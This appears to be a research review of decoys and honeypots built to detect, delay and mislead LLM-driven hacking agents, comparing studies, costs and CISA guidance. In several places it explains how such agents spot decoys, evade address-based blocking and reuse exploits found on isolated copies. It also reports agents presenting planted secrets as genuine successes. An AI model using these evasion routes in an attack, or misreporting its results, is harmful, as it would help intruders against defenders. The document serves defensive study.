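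### Half the calls, but no successful attacks

Wang and colleagues measure AgentSnare's influence with three ratios.

Delay = calls to the decoy / all tool calls

Divert = calls to the decoy after first entering it / all calls after first entering it

Defuse = completion reports that rely on decoy evidence / all completion reports

Delay counts calls, not minutes. A completion report is the agent's statement that it has achieved its goal, with evidence.

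This test used the same four models and 15 web applications as the test of the 13 planted items. Each model again had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Two other honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, used the same hints and entry point. HoneyLLMd is an earlier adaptive system in which GPT-5.4-mini writes the replies. As before, a pairing of model and application counts as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

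| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairings exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings without decoys and in none with AgentSnare. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 successes, so the result is mostly evidence about those two models. If the 29 pairings were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12 percent.

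Tool calls lost to the decoy are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 spent 47 percent of its calls on the decoy, which would leave 106 for other work if it used its full budget of 200. Without decoys, it had exploited 13 of the 15 applications.

Another likely cause is that agents mistook evidence from the decoy for success. They filed 724 completion reports over 180 attempts, about four per attempt, and 648 of those reports relied on such evidence. An agent that believes it has found the secret has less reason to keep attacking the real application. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for everything, because none of the other 76 reports reflected a verified exploit either.

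Wang and colleagues tested which parts of AgentSnare mattered, using another attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. The attacker exploited six of the 15 applications without a defence and none against the full system. It exploited three when the untrained version of the model replaced the trained one. The attacker exploited one when the more powerful GPT-6 Luna wrote content for the ledger and kernel, and four when GPT-6 Luna wrote every reply without the ledger and kernel.

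The difference between one and four suggests that stored facts matter even for a capable model, though the counts are small. But GPT-6 Luna alone absorbed a share of tool calls only 5.8 percentage points lower than the full system did. The share of calls a decoy absorbs is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects the real target.

### Replies that depend on the stage of the attack

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also leaves the real application open, but it adds a few decoy addresses instead of a whole machine. Ordinary users would have no reason to visit these addresses. The first request to one of them returns only a slight hint of a weakness. If the agent keeps probing and its requests become more targeted, a language model makes the weakness look easier to exploit.

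Once the agent seems committed, the decoy replies that privileged access requires an API key, a secret that lets a program use an online service. Some agents then look for a key on their own machine and send it to the defender. This last stage makes AgentTrap a counterattack as well as a way to waste the agent's effort.

The experiment used eight attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The real application had a database flaw through which an agent could retrieve a secret text, or flag. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

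| Defence | Runs that took the real flag | Runs that gave up a key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | – |
| One fixed false reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Adaptive replies, key request after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap prevented eight of the 46 successes. Five of those eight came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all six of their runs against AgentTrap, they gave up a key and failed to take the flag. Eleven of the 16 pairings of agent and model succeeded exactly as often as without a defence. The difference between AgentTrap and the version with a fixed schedule, 38 successes against 43, could easily be due to chance.

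The fixed reply reliably made the agents use more tokens and time, but AgentTrap did not consistently cause the highest use. Wang, Yu and Sun say this is because AgentTrap is designed to steer the agent towards the key request, not to prolong the session.

AgentTrap's effect is much smaller than AgentSnare's, but their tasks also differed. In AgentTrap's tests, nearly every undefended run captured the flag, while in AgentSnare's, attackers with three attempts each succeeded on fewer than half of the pairings. A decoy has little time to work when the agent can quickly exploit the real flaw beside it.

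### Moving the attacker to a copy

A decoy doesn't have to compete with the real target if the agent can no longer reach that target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a router sends suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application. The copy has the same software and flaws, but its own storage and a fake secret.

Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to target. Another designs fake pages, addresses and credentials. During the attack, an ordinary program routes requests without calling a model. It marks a visitor as a suspect after a request that looks like an attack or a burst of requests for missing pages. It treats the suspicion as confirmed when the visitor attacks one of the predicted places, visits a fake address or uses a fake credential. From that request on, it sends everything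 from that visitor to the copy.

The researchers also tested an augmented version with stricter routing rules and a language model that places new false content on the copy during the attack. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker and applications | No defence | Fixed plan | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications used in the design | 26 | 5 | 1 |
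| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Each attacker had one run per application, and nine of the 40 applications had no valid ARTEX run under the fixed plan. The drop is still too large to be due to chance.

ARTEX could still attack successfully, but it was attacking the copy. Under the fixed plan, its exploits worked there in 14 of the 40 original applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. In half of the valid runs on the original 40, the router identified ARTEX within six requests and about 27 seconds. In the median run, 95 percent of requests went to the copy.

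The language model in the augmented version made no clear difference. Across 51 applications with valid ARTEX runs under both versions, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 10 runs with the fixed plan and 17 with the augmented version, a gap that chance could explain (*p* = 0.17). The model began work only after the router had moved the attacker, so it could do little more to protect the real application. The copy is also a working application, which can answer unexpected requests and remember changes on its own. AgentSnare, by contrast, needs its ledger and kernel because it imitates a machine that doesn't exist.

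A router that can identify an attacker after six requests could also block it, and the study did not compare blocking with sending the attacker to the copy. One possible advantage of the copy is that an attacker can leave with false results. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with deception, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 did not submit a planted secret in any of its 80 runs.

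### What the defender pays

An adaptive decoy has to produce a new answer each time the agent tries something new, and the defender pays for each answer. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides' costs. They had a language model imitate the interfaces of 16 small web applications, such as a message board and a shopping cart, by writing every reply. The attacker received a description of the interface and a goal, such as deleting a table from the database.

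In tests of five honeypot models and four attack agents, the agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to a honeypot with model-written replies and 30.7 to one with rule-based replies. The longer sessions give a defender more to learn from, but request counts, like page counts, are a poor measure of wasted effort. The tests also included no real target, so they could not measure whether the honeypots diverted agents from one.

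An agent can send more requests to a worse decoy. In one variation, the honeypot left out the session's history whenever a request didn't seem to need it. Requests from the agent Gemini CLI rose from about 83 to 110 per session. But the honeypot passed only 61 percent of its functional tests, down from 97, and the agent identified it as a honeypot in 66 percent of sessions, up from 38. The agent may have sent some of the extra requests to investigate contradictions.

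Vero and colleagues calculated the cost advantage as the attacker's spending divided by the defender's. It averaged 3.5 in the defender's favour, but varied a lot with the attacker's model. These are the results for a simple agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive model:

| Honeypot model | Attacker's spending per dollar spent by the defender |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.55 |
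| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | $1.20 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | $1.40 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the defender spent about $3.60 for every dollar the attacker spent. The honeypot called its model for every request and had it reread the whole history each time, while the agent could send many requests from one script. An attacker can therefore use up the defender's budget if a decoy calls a model for every request.

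An ARTEX run in the Gingerbread House study shows how large that drain could be. The agent sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload address within about two minutes, and the real application answered each with a simple error. If a model had written those replies at 214 tokens each, the average for Gemini 3 Flash in Honeyval, it would have produced about 6.7 million tokens. At $10 per million, that output would have cost about $67, not counting the text the model would have had to read.

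Defenders can cut these costs by calling large models less often. HydraPoT uses Cowrie for the simplest commands, a local model for moderately hard ones and a cloud model for the rest. When Saengtong and colleagues tested it on 2,179 recorded commands, this lowered the cost from $1.98 to $0.54, and the replies scored within 8 percent of the cloud model's on measures of similarity to a real machine. But the commands were fixed in advance, and a live agent could have reacted to a poor reply by checking further or leaving.

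Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cut usage from about 13,100 to 4,900 tokens per session, partly by having Cowrie answer the commands it could handle and passing only the harder ones to the model. One model, Gemma 4 26B, gave acceptable replies 97 percent of the time when tested alone but only 57 percent inside the honeypot. It also printed its reasoning, such as "The user wants to...", where the attacker expected terminal output. Filters and a few fixed replies raised the rate to about 100 percent on a set of thirteen commands.

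They propose judging a decoy by its Deception Exchange Rate:

DER = Σ *w*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / *C*

Here *B*ᵢ is the effort that attacker *i* wastes, *w*ᵢ is how much that attacker matters to the defender, and *C* is the defender's total cost, including computing, staff time and risk. Unlike the cost per objective, this measure includes the defender's costs. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues measured only the computing part of *C*, so their savings show that the decoy used less computing, but not that attackers wasted more effort.

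AgentSnare used about 134,000 tokens per attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that this many tokens would cost $0.72 to $3.61 with leading commercial models. They count their own small model's tokens as free because it runs on a local graphics processor, but a defender would still have to pay for the processor and its electricity.

For the Gingerbread House, planning cost roughly $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The language model in the augmented version added almost as much to the cost of every attack. With the fixed plan, defenders pay for a model only once per application, but they also have to run the copy.

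### Slow replies and contradictions

The honeypots in Honeyval were slow, with median reply times between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds depending on the model, and agents repeatedly cited delays and timeouts as evidence of a honeypot. DiffusionGemma, a faster model, reduced the delay to 0.6 seconds. Reusing replies stored from earlier experiments cut it to 0.2 seconds, but agents then identified the honeypot in 79 percent of sessions instead of 50. This is likely because an old reply can contradict what the agent has done in the current session.

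AgentSnare answered in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 sessions running at once. Its model is small, and the kernel handles repeated requests by itself. A decoy can therefore be both fast and consistent, provided that stored answers come from the same session's ledger.

However, the ledger keeps AgentSnare consistent only within the decoy, because it doesn't record what the agent does to the real application. If the agent uploads a file through the website and then looks for it from the decoy's command line, the file won't be there, even though the website and the command line appear to belong to the same server. An agent could use this as a simple test for a decoy.

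Teams of agents create a similar problem. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose giving each attacker a separate version of the decoy that persists between visits. If the defender mistakes two agents on the same team for separate attackers, they may find different files on what should be the same machine. To prevent this, the system would score how well a new session matches each known attacker, giving more weight to a reused back door or password than to a shared network address. If the match is unclear, the attacker would see only content that doesn't conflict with any likely match's version of the decoy. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues have not yet tested this part of the system.

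### Real secrets and real targets

A convincing decoy has to resemble the real system, and the resemblance can expose real information. AgentSnare's model receives a description of the server it protects, and the kernel has to keep real secrets out of replies. Claude Opus 4.8 got past the fixed Gingerbread House plan in five runs, and in one of them it received the real secret before the router had identified it as an attacker. The augmented version checks outgoing replies for that secret and moves the visitor to the copy if the secret appears. This works only for secrets that the defender has told the router to look for.

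Agents can also keep working on the real target while they explore the decoy. After entering AgentSnare's decoy, they still made 43 percent of their calls elsewhere, some to the real application and some for work on their own machine. If a decoy takes half of an agent's calls, an attacker can make up for the lost calls by doubling the budget, although false evidence might still mislead the agent.

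The Gingerbread House avoids this only as long as the router recognises the attacker. In the experiments, all the attacker's requests came through one channel, so the router never had to link separate visitors to the same attacker. On the open internet, an attacker who changed address would look like a new visitor and get access to the real application again.

This is a serious weakness because the copy has the same flaws as the original. One agent could develop a working exploit on the copy and pass it to a second agent with a new address. If the defender's plan covers the component that the exploit targets, the router will send the second agent to the copy as well. But the plan missed the vulnerable component in 17 of 39 applications. In those cases, the second agent could send the exploit as its first request and would probably reach the real application.

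## What happens when the agent suspects a trap

An agent can recognise false data and still fail. In the experiments reported in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret, but it still didn't get back from the isolated copy to the real application. An agent may notice a decoy but not act on the suspicion, or act on it and still not find the real target.

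An agent that spots one decoy can still be fooled by another. In five runs from the same experiments, an attack agent labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine.

### Warned and unwarned red-teamers

The most detailed evidence on suspicion comes from human attackers. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional red-teamers attacked a simulated company network. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned participants that it might contain deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 participants.

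Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. In half of the conditions, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on a decoy failed. The full warning was "There may be deception on the network." Participants had to gather as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations, so they had no single target.

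The table shows two measures of progress, both averages per person. One is the number of successful exploits participants reported. The other is the number of intrusion alerts from EternalBlue attacks on real machines. EternalBlue exploits Windows file sharing, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue alerts, real machines |
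|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes than those who didn't (*p* = 0.011). Those who faced decoys and were also warned made the least progress on both measures. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. The apparently large drop from 8.4 to 4.8 depends on what people chose to write down. Some sent no messages during the task, and one sent 304.

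Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned touched their first one after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others. They also used the attack tool Metasploit on more decoys, an average of 3.4 compared with 1.7. But only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. Warned participants seem to have examined more decoys but pursued fewer. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that many went looking for the deception, and one participant said, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception".

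Participants who faced decoys without a warning produced 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, nearly three times as many as any other group. The researchers think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a defender may waste more of an attacker's time on one decoy if the attacker doesn't suspect deception. If the main goal is to protect real machines, it may be better for the attacker to suspect everything.

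Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys. This person had received the warning and also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant reported.

The researchers compared the groups on many measures and did not report most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the published differences may be due to chance. The finding that decoys hinder attackers is well supported because it appears at several stages of the attack, but the extra effect of the warning is less certain. Participants faced no penalty for being caught, and a criminal with more to lose might have stayed further away from anything suspicious.

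### Tracebit repeats the test with agents

In June 2026 Tracebit asked whether deception had similar effects on AI agents. It tested ten models, timing canary alerts and measuring what changed when it told an agent that deception might be present. hrbrmstr describes the study as a replication of Tularosa.

*Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports on 951 attack runs. In 95.9 percent of the runs that compromised the account, the attacker first touched a canary, which alerted the defender.

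The warning reduced the damage. According to Brucato, it can "dramatically cut full compromise", and Tracebit later wrote that warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Neither account gives separate rates for warned and unwarned agents, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The definition of full compromise also matters. In Tracebit's next study, it meant gaining administrator rights and planting a lasting way back in. If the June study used the same definition, a warned agent could steal data without achieving full compromise. It might avoid the most conspicuous actions, such as changing its own permissions, and carry on with quieter ones.

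In an earlier, similar example, Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of several cloud resources to attack. When he reminded the model that one might be a honeypot, it reversed its judgement. This was one exchange with one model, chosen to illustrate a point, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

### Why Honeyquest seems to disagree

*Hacking the Hackers* reports that the models in Honeyquest attacked almost three quarters of the traps they had identified. Suspecting a trap seems to have barely changed what they did, whereas Tracebit's warning changed the outcome of whole attacks.

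The two studies measured different abilities, though.

| | Honeyquest for LLMs | Tracebit's ten-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark lines of text in one reply | Attack a cloud account with tools |
| Mention of traps | In every task | For some agents only |
| Main result | Models attacked traps they had named | Warned agents compromised the account less often |

Honeyquest tested whether a model that noticed a trap left it alone, while Tracebit tested whether a warned agent still achieved its goal. An agent could touch every canary in the account and still fail because it also wasted time on checks or gave up on a real route. The same combination appeared in Tularosa, where warned red-teamers attacked more decoys and made less progress against real machines.

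Honeyquest also had no unwarned group. Its instructions were to mark traps, which in effect told every model that traps might be present. The study therefore couldn't measure whether this warning made the models more cautious.

Even so, surprisingly many models flagged a trap and attacked it anyway. At least three differences between the studies could have contributed to this.

A small increase in caution can have a large effect over a long attack. Suppose an attack requires ten steps and an unwarned agent has a 98 percent chance of completing each one. It completes all ten about 82 percent of the time. If a warning lowers the chance to 90 percent per step, the agent completes all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The warning would lower the result of a questionnaire about single steps by eight points, but it would cut the success rate of a live attack by more than half. The length of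 the task can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reminder in Cox's example changed a single answer.

Participants given Tularosa's vague warning rushed to look for the deception, while people in an earlier pilot study who were specifically told to expect decoys slowed down. Models may be just as sensitive to how a warning is worded. A warning from the agent's operator may also influence a model more than a suspicion it raises by itself, since the operator's instructions define the task.

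Marking a trap had no consequences in Honeyquest. Touching a canary had little effect on Tracebit's agents either, because they could continue after the alert. But an agent can treat detection as harmful if its instructions imply that it is. The prompt in Tracebit's July study included an instruction to act stealthily where possible. If the June prompt included a similar instruction, a warned agent would have had one more reason to avoid traps than the models in Honeyquest had.

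Any of these could be the main cause, and an experiment could separate them. It would run the same agent in the four conditions from Tularosa, vary whether the agent loses its access after touching a decoy, and record which decoys it suspects, which it touches and which real targets it reaches. Warned agents in an account without decoys would be especially informative, because if they also did worse, the warning alone would be reducing success.

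### When it pays to touch a suspected trap

An agent can have good reason to attack something it thinks is probably false. The rule for a target labelled as a canary applies to any suspicious item, so testing one pays when

*pv* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that a password is bait, so *p* is 0.05. A real password would be worth 100 (*v*), and a login attempt uses resources worth 1 (*c*). If touching a trap causes no further loss (*L* = 0), the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 1, so the agent should try the password. If it causes a further loss of 10, the expected gain is still 5 but the expected loss rises to 10.5, so the agent should leave the password alone.

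Solving the rule for *p* gives the lowest probability at which testing pays:

*p* > (*c* + *L*) / (*v* + *L*)

| Loss from touching a trap | Item must be real with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50.5% |

The calculation shows that attacking a recognised trap can be sensible, but it doesn't show that any model attacks one for this reason. A model may also attack because its training rewards thoroughness, or because what it writes about a trap has little influence on its final answer. In Honeyquest, even testing had almost no downside, so marking a line was reasonable at almost any level of suspicion. The 73 percent figure therefore doesn't show whether a model ignored its own suspicion or judged the gamble worth taking.

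In a live attack, the loss *L* depends on the defender's response and on what the agent still has to gain. If touching a trap ends the agent's access, *L* is roughly the value of everything the agent could still have done with that access. This value is high while the agent has many promising leads and drops to almost nothing once it has tried everything else, so the agent may reasonably end its run by trying all the items it had avoided.

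Suppose one real password is hidden among 19 false ones, and the agent can't tell them apart. If nobody responds to failed logins, the agent can keep trying until it finds the real one, which takes 10.5 attempts on average. If the first failed login ends its access, it has only a 5 percent chance of success, because it must pick the real one on its first try. Only the response to a failed login differs between the two cases, and the agent's suspicion doesn't help it in either.

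An attacker can regain some of that chance by using more accounts. Five stolen accounts would let the attacker touch four traps and continue, which raises the chance of success to 25 percent. This works only if the defender disables each account separately instead of blocking the whole group.

Ghifiardi tested how quickly a defender can impose such a loss. On Google Cloud, he gave a simulated attacker a valid key and had it log in to a decoy. The system refused the key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker followed a script, so the test measured the speed of the response, not how an agent would choose to act.

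He also ran a team of five attacking agents, and three of them used a canary key. The system cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after handing them the bait and refused their next 58 requests. Some of those requests used the same canary key again minutes later, so losing access didn't make the agents that sent them abandon it. The other two agents kept their access, so the team lost less than each agent that took the bait.

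A penalty can stop an attack even if the agent doesn't expect it, but it makes the agent more careful in advance only if the agent has some reason to believe that touching a trap has consequences. If a warning mentions only decoys, the agent may think the worst result is a failed login, so a warning that an alert will end its access gives it a much stronger reason to stay away.

### Knowledge is more useful to an attacker than suspicion

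A general warning about decoys can make an agent doubt everything, including real targets. The agent benefits from suspicion only if it gets better at telling real targets from decoys.

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker supplies that knowledge. Rouxii is an attack program in which a language model chooses among fixed tools and judges whether each service it finds is real. The paper compares two versions of the program with the same models, tools and targets. One received only its tools' ordinary results, while the other also received information about known honeypots and how to interpret the evidence.

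With the added knowledge, the agents correctly identified 97 percent of the honeypots, up from 19 percent. They wrongly called a real service a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time. If the prompt had only made them more suspicious, they should also have raised many more false alarms. The informed and uninformed agents had nearly the same evidence available from the services, so the uninformed ones had usually seen what they needed but hadn't drawn the right conclusion.

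The experiment covered eleven arrangements of services and three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, which can run on private hardware. One model, Gemma 4, recognised every copy of a common honeypot even without the extra information, but none of the decoys that imitated industrial equipment. An agent's ability to notice a decoy can therefore depend heavily on how familiar it is with the system being imitated.

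The choice rule shows how valuable this knowledge could be. Suppose again that only 5 percent of the items an agent finds are real. If the agent's judgement has Rouxii's error rates, an item that it judges real has about a 64 percent chance of being real:

(0.05 × 0.993) / (0.05 × 0.993 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.64

That is high enough to justify testing the item even when the penalty for touching a trap equals the value of a real item. The agent can then pursue only the items that pass, so a penalty that would have deterred an uninformed agent no longer protects most of the real targets.

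The error rates probably won't be the same everywhere. The decoys ran widely available honeypot software that researchers had studied in detail, and the information in the prompt was about that software. A canary password in a settings file doesn't run any software, so an agent has to judge it from its surroundings. The only genuine service in the test was a remote login service, so 0.7 percent is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate in a company with hundreds of different systems.

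Rouxii's result is still a problem for defenders who install a standard honeypot and then neglect it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey of 7,605 honeypots in which 27 percent had not been updated for 31 months. Once information about a honeypot is public, an attacker can add it to a prompt with almost no effort, and the information remains useful until the defender changes the honeypot.

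The 97 percent figure measures whether the agent notices decoys, and is weaker evidence of whether it then finds and exploits a real target. Identifying decoys more accurately should help it do so, but an agent that labels every decoy correctly still has to know how to attack the real targets.

### How too much suspicion helps the defender

An agent that mistakes a real target for a trap may protect it better than any decoy could. In Tracebit's October experiment, some agents read a fake penetration-test report, wrongly suspected that real openings were traps, and stopped early, leaving those openings untouched.

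People can make this mistake even when there are no decoys. One Tularosa participant, who had received the warning but had no decoys on the network, reported that it "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails. Another blamed deception for a day without a working exploit. Neither report shows that the warning caused the failure, because some unwarned participants failed too. But someone who expects deception can take any failed attack as evidence of it.

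A real company's network may contain more of this apparent evidence than a test network does. Old servers, abandoned accounts and careless settings can all look planted. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think participants had too little to misinterpret in their tidy simulated network, and that the warning alone might have worked better on a messier one. Such a network would also be a harder test for an attack agent than Rouxii's single genuine service.

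Checking everything is safer than giving up, but it uses up much of what the attacker hoped to gain. Suppose an agent finds 200 items, ten of them real. As before, each real item is worth 100 and each test costs 1. The agent can also make a safe check that costs 3 and always reveals whether an item is real. Checking all 200 items this way would cost 600, while the ten real items are worth 1,000 in total.

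| What the agent does | Net gain if traps cost nothing | Net gain if each trap costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every item | 800 | −1,100 |
| Checks every item, then tests the real ones | 390 | 390 |
| Leaves every item alone | 0 | 0 |

If traps carry no penalty, checking lowers the attacker's gain from 800 to 390, so the agent does better not to check. If each trap carries a penalty of 10, checking is the best choice, but the attacker still ends up with less than half of what it could have gained without the penalty, even though the agent never touches a trap. If the amount each check subtracts from the gain rises to 5, the checks subtract 1,000 in total and the real items return only 990, so the agent does best to leave everything alone.

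Actual checks are less reliable than this, and they take time and money. In Tularosa, warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to target their first real machine, compared with 129 for unwarned ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072), but a delay that long would give a defender 46 more minutes. Each check can also leave traces, so an agent that avoids every canary may still reveal itself by how much it looks at.

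An experienced attacker would check some items more carefully than others. The agent could immediately try leads that are quick and safe to test, and save its checks for those that might end its access. It could also stop checking after finding one good route, since most attacks need only a few real items. Decoys waste less of such an attacker's resources than the table suggests, unless they lie on the route it has to take.

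Tracebit argues that developers will find it very hard to train a model that attacks effectively but doesn't fall for deception, because an attacker has to explore and follow promising leads. This is plausible, but Tracebit has a commercial interest in the claim and has found more capable models harder to deceive. GPT-6 Astra already explores while resisting deception well enough that it usually reached an objective despite all nine of Tracebit's techniques, though at a much higher cost.

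## Using false data in a working network

In most experiments, only attackers come across the decoys. A company's network also has employees, backup programs, security scanners and, increasingly, the company's own AI agents, and any of them can read a false file. The defender has to deceive intruders for years without misleading the company's own staff and software.

### What CISA recommends

In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first detailed guidance on decoys, the 22-page *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. The guidance is not mandatory. According to *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA wrote it for small and medium-sized organisations and for defenders new to decoys. It covers decoys inside an organisation's own network and leaves out internet-facing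 honeypots. CISA rates fake records, credentials and files as low in complexity, and honeypots as medium to high.

The guidance takes three goals from Engage, a planning framework by MITRE. "Expose" means detecting intruders, "Affect" means disrupting or delaying them, and "Elicit" means studying them in a controlled environment. Delay is therefore a stated aim, but Mascellino reports that the practical material covers only detection. CISA expects decoys to help defenders notice intruders sooner. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes Chris Butera, the acting head of the agency's cybersecurity division, calling decoys a "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" way to find someone who already has access.

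As Mascellino and Starks describe it, CISA's guidance addresses intruders who use stolen logins and a system's own administrative tools, so their activity is hard to distinguish from normal work with ordinary monitoring. The guidance has no separate advice for AI attackers, but it also applies to the many attack agents that work this way. CISA does not estimate how long a decoy would delay such an agent.

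### Choosing what to imitate and where to put it

CISA's worked example is a medium-sized water and wastewater organisation. Its defenders use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, to work out which techniques an intruder would probably use and which ones their monitoring would miss. They then place decoys where the gaps are widest (Zorz, 2026, *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*).

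Suppose such a utility discovers that an internal web page has been leaking the key to its customer database. It removes the real key, issues a new one and leaves a canary key on the page. This follows the lesson of Ghifiardi's earlier studies, which is to fix the weakness first and then put the bait where an intruder would have looked for it.

The canary key has to look like one the utility would use. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* warns of two mistakes. A decoy that doesn't suit its surroundings looks artificial, while one that copies real systems too closely can reveal how the organisation builds and names them. If every pump controller has a name like "pump-ctl-north-04", an intruder who finds a decoy called "pump-ctl-north-05" learns what to search for. The utility can limit what a decoy reveals by imitating only what an intruder at that point could already see.

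CISA uses the word tripwire for any decoy rigged to raise an alarm. According to Zorz, a good tripwire reflects the behaviour of likely attackers, stands apart from normal activity, works with the organisation's existing monitoring, and comes with a clear response procedure. CISA's examples include a fake spreadsheet, "Project_Metrics.xlsx", on a shared drive and an administrator's credential that nobody should ever use.

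A planted spreadsheet is riskier than a planted credential because a curious employee might open it, and so might a search program or an AI assistant that summarises the drive. A credential can sit in a file that many people read and raise an alarm only when someone tries to log in with it. This causes fewer false alarms, but it misses some intruders that an alarm on opening the file would catch, because an agent may read the credential and never try it.

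### A private record of what is false

The utility's staff need a way to find out that the key is a canary. Otherwise a programmer may report it as a leak, or an administrator may delete it while tidying up. A useful record lists where each decoy is, what is false about it, who maintains it, which alert it triggers and when to replace it.

This record is also the most valuable document an intruder could find, because it would make the decoys trivial to recognise. Rouxii's agents recognised nearly all honeypots using only general information about them. The utility should therefore keep the list outside the network that the decoys protect and let only a few people read it. Everyone else can use the monitoring system, which can look up an alert's number without showing the whole list.

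False logs are harder to manage than false credentials because people and programs rely on logs. If a planted entry records a security update that was never installed, an administrator may skip the real update, and a program that checks for missing patches may mark the server as safe. After a break-in, an investigator may build a timeline around an event that never happened. A fake report that labels a real database as a canary could lead staff to ignore an intruder who is copying it.

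The defender can reduce the danger by writing false entries only to copies of logs that no monitoring tool collects, and by keeping true versions elsewhere. Even so, short all-clears seem a poor choice, because they had almost no effect on newer agents in Wang and colleagues' test and are among the deceptions most likely to mislead the defender's own side. A canary key carries less of this risk, since nobody relies on it to plan maintenance.

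### From alert to cut-off

An alert can trigger a response without waiting for a person. In Ghifiardi's third study, the Google Cloud test, a gateway in front of the record service cut off an attacker within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker held a valid key, so only the alert could stop it. The decoy was OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot that reports login attempts.

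1. The attacker logged in to the decoy, and OpenCanary recorded the attempt.

2. Thirteen milliseconds later, the gateway blocked that client.

3. The attacker asked to export the records with its valid key. The gateway refused 76 milliseconds after the block began.

The 303 milliseconds also include the test program's own delays. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Both are single measurements on one small server, so they show that a fast response is possible, but not how a busy system would perform.

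Making the cut-off fast was easier than making it safe. An intruder who can forge an alert could use an automatic cut-off to block the company's own programs. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted only alerts that came from the honeypot's verified address and were relayed with a secret signature, and it rejected any that were more than 30 seconds old or that it had already received. It rejected a forged alert from the attacker, a badly signed one and a repeated one. The attacker also failed to regain access by claiming to be a different client.

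The gateway's weak point is that it blocks clients by network address, which attackers can change constantly. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, November 2026) describes a campaign in which users of ARTEX and related tools sent almost every request through a different home or internet-provider address, using more than 220 addresses against one target. Blocking one address after a canary alert would have stopped roughly one request. Ghifiardi acknowledges that blocking by address can also block innocent clients that share an address with the attacker.

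Tying the block to the stolen account or login session would deal with both problems until the attacker uses another account. Ghifiardi lists this as future work. His gateway also kept its list of blocked clients only in memory, so a restart would have let them back in.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

For his fourth study, Ghifiardi added a legitimate agent that was supposed to export records while a team of other agents attacked the same service. He ran four such contests, one with scripts and three with small language models.

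| What drove the agents | What happened to the legitimate agent |
|---|---|
| A fixed script | Exported the records before and after the attackers lost access |
| A model with 4 billion parameters | Used the canary key and lost access |
| A model with 9.7 billion parameters, three-minute limit | Ran out of time |
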